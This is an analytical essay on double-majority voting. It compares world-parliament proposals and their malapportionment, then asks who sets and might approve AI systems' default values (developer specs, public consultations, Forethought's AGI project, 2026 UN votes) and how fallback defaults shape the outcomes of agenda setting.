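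Clark and Sohn's plan balanced states and people inside a single chamber, as the German Bundesrat does. *A World Parliamentary Assembly*, another chapter of the same book, notes that they considered a second chamber but did not recommend one. Their amendments needed ratification by two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. American and Soviet negotiators agreed on an outline for general disarmament in 1961, but Baratta writes that the Cuban missile crisis and the Vietnam War drew attention away from it.

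### The Binding Triad

Richard Hudson wanted to keep the existing Assembly and change how it counts votes. He was a journalist who had reported on the UN for 20 years, according to Silva (1990), in *Binding Triad, Anyone?*. Bummel (2018), in *A Renewed World Organization for the 21st Century*, gives the rule. A resolution would bind every country if the countries in favour

1. made up two thirds of the UN's members,
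2. contained a majority of the world's population, and
3. paid a majority of the UN's regular budget.

Each government would cast one vote, counted in all three ways. Apart from the financial count, this is a double majority with block voting.

The three requirements protect different groups. If every member votes, 65 countries can block a resolution under the first requirement, and the 65 least populous have about 1 percent of the world's people. Under the third, the five largest contributors could have blocked any resolution in 2019–2021, when they paid 53 percent of the budget. China's share has since risen from 12 to about 20 percent, so the United States, China, Japan and Germany can now block a resolution by themselves.

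The Binding Triad would need a Charter amendment, because the Charter lets the Assembly recommend but not legislate. World Federalist Movement – Canada (2017) published a proposal to avoid an amendment. The Assembly would resolve that some of its resolutions are binding if two thirds of the members voting approve them and the approving members have at least half of the world's population. This would be much easier to adopt than an amendment, but a country that voted against it could reasonably object that the Assembly cannot give itself a power that the Charter withholds.

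### An advisory assembly first

Most recent campaigners would leave the General Assembly to governments and add a chamber for citizens. The International Campaign for a United Nations Parliamentary Assembly, founded in 2007, wants to begin with an advisory body whose members could come from national parliaments or be directly elected.

Article 22 of the Charter allows the General Assembly to create subsidiary bodies, and the permanent members have no veto over such a decision. Campaigners disagree about how many votes creating a parliamentary assembly this way would take. Bummel, who leads the organisation Democracy Without Borders, thinks a simple majority is enough. According to *A World Parliamentary Assembly*, the decision would probably count as an "important question", which requires a two-thirds majority, or 129 countries if all of them vote. Another option in the paper is for about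 30 countries to start the assembly by a separate treaty and let others join later.

The model is the European Parliament, which began in 1958 with 142 members from six national parliaments. Voters first elected it directly in 1979, and it now makes many European laws jointly with the member governments. An advisory assembly can therefore acquire power, but the six founding states were neighbouring democracies that had already agreed to make some laws together, which the UN's members have not.

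Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff would distribute the advisory seats by a formula that the geographer Joseph Schwartzberg had devised for the General Assembly. A country's weight is

$$W = \frac{P + C + M}{3}$$

where *P* is its share of world population, *C* its share of the world economy and *M* its equal share as one of 193 members. China had 18.5 percent of the population, 16.9 percent of the economy and 0.5 percent of the membership, so its weight was 12 percent. Dividing by the weight of the smallest member gives China 69 seats. After 16 years, the seats would depend only on the square root of population.

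They leave open whether this assembly should ever do more than advise. They would also change the General Assembly so that its votes follow the same formula and voters eventually elect its members. Neither chamber would then give countries equal votes.

Lopez-Claros, Groff and Dahl proposed a different second chamber in an earlier version of their plan, set out in *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*. It was for civil society organisations, and its members would speak for causes such as human rights instead of countries. It too would begin as an advisory body. The plan included a double majority, but in a 24-member Executive Council that would replace the Security Council. Important decisions there would need 16 votes, including a majority of the eight most populous members and a majority of the other 16.

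### Bummel's two chambers

Bummel's plan is the clearest example of a world legislature with two vetoes. Governments would keep their equal votes in the General Assembly. A World Parliamentary Assembly of up to 800 delegates would represent citizens, with two seats for every country and the remaining seats allocated in proportion to population. Delegates would vote as individuals and sit in political groups, each with at least 25 members from three or more world regions.

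A global law would need three quarters or four fifths of the votes in both chambers. If it affected budgets or the economy, the countries in favour would also have to be contributing two thirds of the organisation's budget between them. Even then, a quarter of the world's national parliaments could stop the law by objecting within nine months. Bummel would introduce this system through a Charter review conference, and the result would need the same ratifications as Clark and Sohn's amendments.

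The table compares the three largest countries' seats in these assemblies with their share of the total population of UN member states. The seat numbers are based on each plan's own population figures, which are older.

| | Total seats | China | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population in 2025 | | 17% | 18% | 4% |
| Clark and Sohn | 568 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Advisory assembly, first 16 years | 567 | 12.2% | 8.1% | 8.5% |
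| Advisory assembly, square-root rule | 796 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Bummel's citizens' chamber | 796 | 10.6% | 9.3% | 2.6% |

Even the chambers meant to represent citizens give Indian and Chinese voters much less than a proportional share. Bummel defends this as a compromise that both large and small countries could accept. But the General Assembly would already protect small countries in his plan, so they would have an advantage in both chambers.

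### How unequal equal votes would be

According to United Nations estimates for 2025, India has about 1.46 billion people and Tuvalu about 9,500. The ratio is roughly 154,000 to 1, compared with 69 to 1 between California and Wyoming.

The 97 least populous members, a bare majority, have about 283 million people between them. That is fewer than the United States has, and 3.5 percent of the total for all members. India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together contain a majority of the people but have only 7 of the 193 votes.

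The next table compares the US Senate with three ways of dividing votes among the UN's members. The German scale gives each country as many votes as a German state of the same population would have in the Bundesrat. The wider scale comes from the prize-competition plan by Lopez-Claros and colleagues. It gives 40 seats to each of the three largest countries and one seat to each of the 40 smallest, with six steps in between.

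| | US Senate | Equal votes | German scale, 3 to 6 votes | Wider scale, 1 to 40 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malapportionment index | 36% | 62% | 58% | 29% |
| Smallest population share that can form a majority | 18% | 3.5% | 6% | 24% |
| Smallest seat share that a population majority can hold | 18% | 3.6% | 4.5% | 26% |
| Representation per person, smallest unit compared with largest | 69 times | 154,000 times | 77,000 times | 3,900 times |

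Germany's scale would hardly lower the index. More than a hundred countries have over seven million people, enough for the maximum of six votes, so Switzerland would have as many votes as India. Even multiplying the population thresholds by 100 would lower the index only to about 60 percent. The scale works in Germany because the largest state has fewer than 30 times as many people as the smallest. Countries differ far more in population, so a limit of two to one between the largest and smallest vote would give them nearly equal votes.

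The wider scale makes the General Assembly less malapportioned than the US Senate, although a resident of Tuvalu would still have thousands of times as much representation as a resident of India. This disparity would have a limited effect on votes, because Tuvalu would hold only one of 758 seats.

Bummel's citizens' chamber does poorly by the same calculation. Almost half of its seats are divided equally among countries, so its index is almost half of 62 percent, or about 30 percent. The Australian Senate, which is supposed to represent states, has about the same index. The 159 least populous countries, with about a fifth of the people, would send half of the chamber's delegates.

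### Citizens' delegates from autocracies

In many countries, the government would choose the citizens' delegates regardless of the rules. *A World Parliamentary Assembly* itself asks how anyone could stop China from filling its seats with Communist Party members. It cites Jeffrey Laurenti, who considers undemocratic governments an insurmountable obstacle.

Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff reply that autocracies already sit in the General Assembly, which has still endorsed democratic government. They expect a clear democratic majority in the new chamber and would rather include everyone than wait. Their evidence is The Economist's index for 2018, which classed 53 of 167 countries as authoritarian. But another 39 were "hybrid" regimes, and only 75, or 45 percent, were full or flawed democracies. The democratic majority is therefore less certain than they suggest.

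The proposals include minimum qualifications, secret ballots when parliaments choose delegates, and legal protection for delegates whose governments punish them. Bummel suggests that the delegates might vote in secret too. Secrecy could free some delegates from pressure by their governments, but it would prevent voters in democracies from checking how their delegates voted.

China would have about 85 delegates in the second chamber under Bummel's plan. If they all followed instructions from Beijing, the Chinese government would control its vote in the first chamber and more than a tenth of the votes in the second. This would damage the second chamber's reputation and make it a weaker check on the first. Starting with a treaty among democracies would avoid this, but such an assembly could not claim to represent the world.

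### Whether the great powers would accept it

Sheppard (2000), in *Towards a U.N. World Parliament*, warns that great powers will paralyse or abandon any institution that ignores their power. His example is a 1985 American law that withheld money from the UN until the largest contributors got more weight in budget votes. That law and another cut US payments by more than half.

An advisory assembly largely avoids this problem because it cannot outvote anyone, but a legislature would still face it. Adding a population count would satisfy only some of the great powers. India and China would gain much influence, but Russia has less than 2 percent of the world's people, and Britain and France have less than 1 percent each, so a population count could not replace the vetoes these three now hold.

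Counting contributions, as Hudson and Bummel propose, would do more for the United States, but it would also give rich countries a veto unrelated to representing people. *The General Assembly* acknowledges the objection that giving the rich a bigger voice because of their money is fundamentally unjust.

Bummel also appeals to political momentum. The permanent members cannot stop a review conference from meeting or recommending a new charter, and he thinks they might then find it hard to refuse it. But any one of them could still block the changes by not ratifying them. It would not have to defend a formal veto in the Security Council, and it would lose little by delaying.

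### How much two majorities would pass

Bummel's thresholds would make it easy to block laws. Under a three-quarters rule, the 49 least populous countries could block any law in the General Assembly, although they have 0.4 percent of the world's population. Under a four-fifths rule, the 39 least populous, with 0.2 percent, could do the same. These countries would rarely all agree, but a large country looking for allies would need relatively few of them.

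Bummel accepts that only laws with strong support would pass. He compares his rule with treaty negotiations by consensus, where a single government can block agreement or dilute the text, and even a four-fifths requirement is an improvement on that. He would also let groups of willing countries adopt rules for themselves.

The comparison is less favourable for treaties adopted without consensus. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state signed it and no NATO member approved it. Two of the 122, the Holy See and Palestine, are UN observers, not members, so under the Binding Triad the ban would have fallen nine countries short of two thirds of the UN's members. It would also have failed the population count, because the nuclear-armed states and NATO members that stayed out have about 52 percent of the world's people. As an ordinary treaty, it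 could still take effect among the countries that wanted it.

A double majority would therefore have prevented most countries from imposing disarmament on most people. Supporters of the rule could call that a success, but Clark, Sohn and Hudson had hoped to overcome the nuclear powers' refusal, and a population count gives those powers another way to refuse.

### The campaigns in 2025 and 2026

The UN still has no parliamentary assembly. Supporters of the campaign for one include the European and Pan-African parliaments and more than 1,500 current and former legislators. Lopez-Claros and Bummel (2021), in *A World Parliamentary Assembly as a Catalyst for Enhanced International Cooperation*, report that over 100 Japanese lawmakers joined in December 2020. But none of these supporters has a vote in the General Assembly, and too few governments have joined them.

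Some of the same people have since worked on a more cautious plan. Global Governance Forum's *A Second United Nations Charter* (2024) keeps one vote per country in the General Assembly and gradually adds a Parliamentary Assembly. Acting together, the two bodies could override a Security Council veto in exceptional situations. The Forum's follow-up, *Protocols Complementary to the Second United Nations Charter*, explains that the two bodies could make binding law only under strict conditions, when human survival is at stake. The drafters kept the veto because they thought abolishing it would almost certainly drive the most powerful countries out, and they are counting on those countries to accept the risk of an override rather than leave.

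Other campaigners are focusing on the review conference. Article 109 of the Charter allows one if two thirds of the General Assembly and any nine of the Security Council's 15 members vote for it. The Charter's drafters expected the first conference by 1955, but none has been held. A coalition named after the article formally launched in 2025 to demand one, according to the Stimson Center's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*, a policy brief from June 2026. The World Federalist Movement's *Reviving Article 109* presents the conference as a legal way around the Security Council's paralysis. The conference would at least give the proposals a formal hearing, with one vote for each country.

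The Global Governance Forum has also published draft rules for the Parliamentary Assembly's composition and for UN finances, and planned others for 2026 on disarmament and a peace force. It wrote none for AI because it expected the technology to change so quickly that a separate protocol could be obsolete almost immediately.

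## Who sets the default values of AI systems, and who might approve them

Companies set the default values of the AI systems they develop, because no international body does. If someone asks a chatbot whether abortion should be legal, without instructions on how to answer, the chatbot could argue for one answer, set out the arguments on each side or decline to discuss the subject. If a novelist asks for an explicit sex scene, the chatbot could write it in full, tone it down or refuse. Laws and customs on both subjects differ greatly between countries, but developers often choose the same default for every country.

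Some developers train their models to follow long public documents that explain these choices, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Under the version of the constitution published in January 2026, Claude should normally discuss the ethics of abortion without volunteering an opinion. A business that builds a product on Claude can change this default, for instance in a debating app that argues for one side.

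### How developers consult the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to compare the Model Spec with public opinion. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their answers in their native language.

The participants did not read the Model Spec. The exercise instead used sample requests on which people might reasonably disagree:

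1. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests, with four possible responses to each.
2. The participant ranked the responses, explained the ranking and wrote criteria for a good response.
3. An AI model ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec.
4. Researchers looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted changes to the Model Spec. In a parallel test, an AI model did the same.
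5. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which changes to adopt.

On average, participants agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure depends on how the AI model interpreted the Model Spec, and is not the share of participants who approved of the document. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. The average is also least informative about the subjects on which people disagreed most, where choosing a default is hardest.

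The reviewers weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, product plans and risks that a single conversation would not reveal, such as large-scale political manipulation. They adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. They had good reasons to consider more than the rankings, but the participants had no veto, and OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

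The sample was also too small for a count by country. About 670 participants lived outside the United States, an average of 37 in each of the other 18 countries. Even a random sample of 37 people has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so it could not show which side had a majority in a closely divided country. A count of participants would not have represented the world's people either, because Americans made up a third of the sample but are 4 percent of the world's population.

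The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in AI, reaches more countries. Through its Global Dialogues, it regularly asks about a thousand people from dozens of countries what they want from AI and what worries them. The samples from most countries are again small, and no developer has to follow the results.

In 2023 the same organisation helped Anthropic ask roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. Anthropic's staff wrote the current constitution, with comments from outside experts, and the company can revise it without anyone else's consent.

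### Forethought's plan for an international project

No company or international body is known to have approved AI defaults by a double majority. The closest proposal is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI. The plan defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.

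The project is modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the production of advanced chips. The members would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project without its permission.

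Votes would depend on equity, meaning shares in the project. The table compares the planned division of equity with United Nations population estimates for 2025.

| Holder | Share of equity | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 4% |
| The eight other founding members together | 15% | 5% |
| Other countries and companies that buy equity | Up to 23% | Depends on who buys |
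| Countries in good standing | 10% | Up to 91% |

Countries in good standing are those that stay outside the project but follow its limits on training and do not attack its members. Half of their 10 percent would be split equally among countries, and the other half in proportion to population.

Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. Major decisions include changing the fundamental values in the AI's model specification, deploying a model, and releasing its weights, the numbers that determine how it works.

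This is a double majority, but the second requirement would probably be the only real limit on the United States at first. Companies would have no votes, and the 10 percent for countries in good standing seems to be mainly a share of the profits, because Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If only the founders had votes, the United States would have 52 of 67, or 78 percent. It would still need the support of five of the other eight founders. The five least populous are New Zealand, the Netherlands, Australia, Canada and South Korea. The United States and these five countries, with 6 percent of the world's people, could change the AI's fundamental values.

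The draft treaty in the plan's appendix does not include the separate requirement for founding members. Under that text, the United States could change the values by itself until other countries had bought more than 11 percent of the equity.

The population-based part of the plan would do little to change this. If every country outside the founding group were in good standing, India would receive about 1 percent of the total equity and Tuvalu less than 0.03 percent. Even if these shares carried votes, India would have about 1 percent of the votes, despite having 18 percent of the world's people. A double majority with a population count would give India and China a large say over fundamental values, whereas under this plan neither could become a founding member and both would have to buy equity to gain significant influence.

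Forethought admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but argues that the United States would otherwise probably control AGI alone. It thinks a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate but less feasible, and would require more concessions to authoritarian governments. It leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes that the United States would not accept China as a member.

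The defence is reasonable if those are the only alternatives, since a veto for four of America's allies is better than no veto. But it does not show that these countries would use the veto for anyone else's benefit. As in the Global Environment Facility and the Montreal Protocol, the safeguard goes to countries whose cooperation the project needs. Forethought describes this rough plan as work in progress and does not currently intend to develop it further.

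### Two United Nations votes, counted by country and by population

The United Nations General Assembly has voted on how countries should discuss AI, but not on the default values of AI systems. Two votes in 2026 show how governments might divide if they had to approve those values.

The first concerned a scientific panel of 40 experts, which would assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects. In August 2025 the Assembly had agreed without a vote to establish the panel, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. On 12 February 2026 it appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations press release.

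The second vote was on a Russian draft resolution about the same panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a related series of talks. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters and includes every UN member, approved the draft on 24 November, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The full Assembly is due to vote on it in December.

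*Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations. The draft also calls for more access to the technology for developing countries, and excludes military uses.

All reports give 79 votes in favour and 57 against. Russian outlets report 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47, citing the UN's press release. The difference does not affect the calculations below.

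| | Scientific panel, February | AI governance draft, November |
|---|---|---|
| For and against | 117 to 2 | 79 to 57 |
| Yes votes as a share of yes and no votes | 98% | 58% |
| Yes votes as a share of all 193 members | 61% | 41% |
| World population in countries that voted yes | At least 19% | At least 45% |
| World population in countries that voted no | 4% | Between 13% and 40% |

The 19 percent figure for February is a minimum because it counts only China and Russia. The Associated Press reports that both voted yes, as did American allies in Europe and Asia and many developing countries, so the true figure is much higher. The panel clearly won both counts among the countries that voted. But 72 members did not take part, and the panel would have fallen 12 countries short of the two thirds that Hudson's Binding Triad requires.

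The November result is closer. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) lists Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among the countries in favour, and EconoTimes adds Mexico. Together with Russia and the draft's co-sponsors (Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua), these countries are home to about 45 percent of the world's people.

EconoTimes also identifies opponents, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. If all 27 EU members voted no, the identified opponents number 36 and have about 13 percent of the world's people. Even if the other 21 votes against came from the most populous remaining countries, the opponents' share would be about 40 percent. Among the countries that voted yes or no, the draft therefore won by both number of countries and population.

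The measure voted on in November would have failed if abstentions had counted as votes against, because the 79 countries that supported it are well short of a majority of 193. The Council of the European Union and the Global Environment Facility both count abstentions this way. A body that approved AI defaults by double majority would have to decide whether to do the same, and the November vote suggests that this choice could determine the result.

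Both population counts use block voting, so India's government alone accounts for 18 of the 45 percentage points in November. About half of the people in the twelve identified countries live under authoritarian governments, including those of China, Russia and Egypt. These governments' votes are weak evidence of what their people want from AI.

The votes are even weaker evidence about particular defaults. Brazil and Iran both supported the November draft, but they could easily disagree about how a chatbot should discuss religion. Opponents also had different reasons for objecting. According to EconoTimes, Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure, while the EU thought the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had started.

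### The American case against global control

The United States objects to the U.N.'s role as well as the procedure. After the February vote, its representative Lauren Lovelace said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", AP reports. She argued that authoritarian governments could use international bodies to promote surveillance and control. The United States preferred to work with like-minded countries and wanted to develop AI as fast as it could.

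The United States has become more opposed to global governance of AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, from the Arms Control Association, a research and campaign group, reports that the United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but later voted against a similar one, warning that it could lead to a global regime with central control over the technology. At the Security Council in September 2026, the American representative again rejected global governance of AI, while China's called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

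Giving authoritarian governments a vote on default values is a serious concern. A majority of governments could agree, for example, that chatbots should avoid criticising heads of state. Counting votes by population might not stop them if each government casts all of its country's votes as a block.

The argument is a good reason not to let authoritarian governments choose the defaults, but it is less convincing as a defence of the present arrangement, in which a few companies choose them for people in other democracies. A voter in Brazil cannot remove the American government or the board of an American company. She can use another product, but her choice is limited if the leading ones come from a few companies in two countries.

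### Demands for a say from other countries

The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries at the UN that often speaks jointly with China, wants an international framework in which developing countries help make the rules. Iraq's representative, speaking for the group in August 2025, called for their "full inclusion", according to the United Nations. Uruguay's representative repeated the demand in February and regretted that anyone had called a vote on the panel.

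Developing countries have little part in existing arrangements. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 of the UN's 193 member states were not involved in any of seven prominent AI governance initiatives, a figure also cited in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026). Most of the excluded countries were in the global South.

These countries expect different things from a UN process. Cuba said in November that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI and writing its rules. Zambia abstained because developing countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Global Dialogue. A government that could not afford to send experts or study the proposals would gain little from an equal vote.

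Governments that want influence over AI governance also do not necessarily want to vote on a chatbot's answers. Much of the disagreement in November was about access to technology, development aid and which UN body should do what. Some governments may prefer to regulate AI products at home. The EU already does so, and a company that wants to sell there has a strong reason to comply. A small country can pass similar laws, but a company could leave its market at little cost. Small countries therefore have more to gain from acting together, through a double majority or a common regional law.

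### Letting users choose

A third view is that users can choose values for themselves, so neither companies nor governments should choose them for everyone. OpenAI offers personalisation and custom personalities partly because it accepts that no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everybody.

User choice works well when a response mainly affects the person who asked for it. For example, each user could decide whether a chatbot gives them frank political opinions, without having to persuade a majority. User choice would also protect minorities without a country of their own, such as the Kurds, better than a second count by country could.

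Even when users can change an AI system's settings, many never do, so the default still matters. Developers also have to decide which settings to offer. A user's choice can affect other people, as when a campaign asks for thousands of political messages, each written to persuade a particular voter. Those voters have an interest in what the setting allows, though they did not choose it. OpenAI considered this kind of risk in its internal review and said that more consequential changes would need further deliberation and expert advice.

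User choice can therefore reduce the number of questions that need a collective decision, but some would remain. OpenAI suggests that future work could produce several defaults, each based on different values. Someone would still have to decide which one a new user gets first.

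## What applies when the two majorities disagree

If two chambers cannot agree on a new law, the old one normally stays in force. An AI system in use also has to do something while a decision is pending. If a novelist asks a chatbot for an explicit scene, the chatbot will respond somehow, even if a world body has approved no default. A vote against a proposed default is therefore also a vote for the fallback, and the choice of fallback affects which proposals the body will approve.

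### Why a bad fallback helps the proposer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) explains this effect with a model of local budget referendums. An official who wants to spend as much as possible, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget. Voters can accept or reject it but cannot amend it. If they reject it, they get a fallback set by law, perhaps last year's budget or no money at all. Voters who much prefer a smaller budget will still vote yes if the fallback is worse. The official can therefore propose the largest budget that half of the voters find no worse than the fallback.

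One of their examples is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will agree to spend on a new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, they will approve a design so expensive that they all would have preferred a cheaper one.

The official loses this power if the fallback is already at or above the budget the median voter wants, because a majority will then reject any increase. Voters can therefore be better off if the official is allowed to raise a modest tax without asking them, since the official can then no longer threaten them with no service.

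### A double majority on a scale from 0 to 10

Suppose a world body has to decide how explicit a chatbot's fiction may be by default, from 0 (nothing sexual) to 10 (no limits). Among countries, the deciding voter, whose support completes a majority, prefers 4. By population, the deciding voter prefers 6. The proposer wants 9.

The example assumes that opinions differ along one dimension and that each voter prefers the option nearer to her own position. As in Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer makes a single offer and knows what the voters want, and indifferent voters vote yes.

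| Fallback | Countries accept | Population accepts | Result with both majorities | Result with a population majority alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 10 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 to 5 | 5 to 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 9 | 0 to 9 | 3 to 9 | 9 | 9 |

The deciding country prefers 4, so if the fallback is 0, it will accept anything up to 8, which is equally far from 4. The proposer can therefore win 8, which neither deciding voter would have chosen. If the fallback is 2, the most the proposer can win is 6. A fallback of 5 cannot change, because the countries would only move it down and the population would only move it up. Nor can any other fallback from 4 to 6.

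The double majority restrains this proposer more than a population majority alone would whenever the fallback is below 6. At 6 or above, the population would reject any increase anyway, so also requiring a majority of countries makes no difference. But the double majority also keeps any fallback between the two deciding voters' positions in place, even if nobody chose it for a good reason. Requiring more than a simple majority in each count would usually widen that range.

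With a fallback of 9, both deciding voters would prefer 5, but the proposer already has what it wants, so it has no reason to propose a change. The body could correct this only if someone else could also make proposals. Voting on several subjects together could also change the results. Some countries might accept more explicit fiction in return for stricter privacy rules, so a fallback of 5 might no longer be impossible to change.

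### The evidence from school budgets

Oregon provided a good test of the model. School districts there could spend a certain amount without a vote but needed voters' approval to spend more. The amount depended on what the district had spent in 1916, so it varied widely and was zero in many districts.

*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) covers 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. Voters approved 69 budgets at the first attempt, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. First proposals averaged $957 per student.

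Ladha and colleagues estimated that schools needed about $211 per student to stay open. Proposals were 14.3 percent higher in districts where voters believed the fallback was just under that amount than in those where they believed it was just over, though the estimate has a wide range, from roughly 4 to 25 percent. The threat of closure was real, since failed referendums had closed some schools for several months.

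Above $211, the evidence does not fit the simple model, which predicts that proposals should fall as the fallback rises. A fallback 10 percent higher was associated with proposals about 1.8 percent higher. Romer and Rosenthal's later work suggested that a higher fallback could either raise or lower proposals if the proposer did not know who would vote. The results therefore give more support to the claim that proposers can exploit the threat of closure than to the claim that every improvement in the fallback weakens them.

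Voters also behaved as if their schools received no state aid, although it averaged $229 per student. They thought the fallback was worse than it was, which helped the proposer. A developer could gain the same advantage if governments overestimated the harm of rejecting its proposed default.

A later change in Oregon's law provides more direct evidence. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

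Some proposers use this power more than others. In *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1987), Romer, Rosenthal and Munley examined 544 school districts in New York State, where 142 budgets failed at the first vote. Large districts behaved more as if they wanted the biggest possible budget, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted.

### Budgets that lapse and budgets that continue

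Legislatures have used both harsh and mild fallbacks for the same decision. Until 1980, US federal agencies generally kept working when their funding lapsed. The Attorney General then concluded that the law required them to stop most work, so a failure to agree on funding can now shut down part of the government.

The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Better Budget Process Initiative*, which argues for automatic funding, reports that despite the threat of a shutdown, Congress had passed all its spending bills on time in only 3 of 44 years. Congress usually avoids a shutdown by temporarily extending existing funding. It failed to do so for 35 days in 2018–2019. That shutdown delayed pay for 800,000 workers, and the economy was still about $3 billion worse off after they were paid.

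Two longer shutdowns have followed, one of 43 days in 2025 and one that closed the Department of Homeland Security for 76 days in 2026, according to NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown* (2026). Democrats held out for health insurance subsidies in the first and limits on immigration enforcement in the second. They got neither, although the 2026 agreement left out money for the two agencies they most wanted to restrict. The model explains why a side that dislikes the fallback may eventually give way, but not why this takes 76 days, because the proposer in the model always knows what the others will accept.

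Twenty states automatically continue at least part of their budgets when a new budget is late. Rhode Island's law, quoted in ITR Foundation's *Avoid the D.C. Dysfunction*, gives each department the same amount as in the previous year. In 2018, five of these 20 states (25 percent) passed their budgets late, compared with eight of the other 30 (27 percent). The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget takes this as evidence that automatic funding does little to delay agreement. But one more late budget among the 20 would have raised their rate to 30 percent, higher than that of the other states.

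A longer study suggests the opposite. Lassen's *Lessons from state governments about the government shutdown* describes data on most states from 1988 to 2007, when almost a quarter of budgets were late. States that softened the consequences of a late budget had late budgets more often, and the delays lasted longer. Lassen thinks this may be mainly because states with frequent delays pass laws to make them less harmful. Both comparisons are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a legislature changed its fallback.

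An automatic budget can last a long time. North Carolina was still without a new budget more than halfway through one fiscal year, according to ITR Foundation's *Iowa’s No-Shutdown Rule Clears First Funnel*. Continuing the old budget also favours old priorities. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026) explains that a full-year extension of federal funding would generally prevent new programmes from starting unless Congress made exceptions.

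Delay can also help whichever side expects to become stronger. Federal funding is due to run out on 11 December 2026, a few weeks before Democrats take control of both chambers. *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, reports that the Democratic senator Patty Murray wants to extend existing funding into early 2027 to give the new majority as much leverage as possible over the final budget.

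### The developer's default or the last approved one

The simplest fallback for an AI system is whatever its developer currently uses. Delay would then favour the developer, especially if it could keep revising the default while the body argued. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the law sets the fallback and the proposer cannot change it, but a developer that wanted 9 on the ten-point scale could set its default at 9 and make no proposal. Freezing the default when the body begins its work would limit this, but a developer that expected the freeze could change the default beforehand.

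The developer's default reflects one company's judgment, so it is not neutral. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. That process may produce careful rules, but it does not produce a compromise between countries.

The last default that both majorities approved has a better claim to legitimacy. Like existing law or Rhode Island's budget, it stays in force until a replacement is approved. This favours whoever won the previous vote, but it still allows some change. Suppose the approved default is 5, and opinion then shifts so that the deciding country prefers 6 and the deciding voter by population prefers 8. Both will accept anything from 5 to 7, so a proposer who wants 9 can get 7.

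This fallback cannot help with the first decision, because the body has not yet approved anything. It also leaves gaps when developers add new abilities. A default for written fiction may not settle how a system should respond to a request for a realistic video, so somebody has to decide whether the old rule covers it.

### Defaults that expire

An expiry date would force the body to reconsider a default, but something must still apply after that date. If the last approved default were 5 and it expired to 0, the proposer could win 8, whereas it could have won nothing with 5 still in force. Romer and Rosenthal made a similar criticism of sunset laws, which end government programmes unless legislators renew them. They thought the threat of ending a programme that most legislators want to keep could strengthen the agency that proposes its budget.

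If a default expires while the two majorities disagree, delay favours whoever minds the expiry least. For example, if the AI would then stop answering medical questions, a country with plenty of doctors could wait longer than one where many people relied on the chatbot. The Australian Senate had similar leverage in 1975, when the government was running out of money. Expiry is therefore a poor way to be neutral, though the body could use it safely if the previously approved default then took effect again.

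### Declining to take a side

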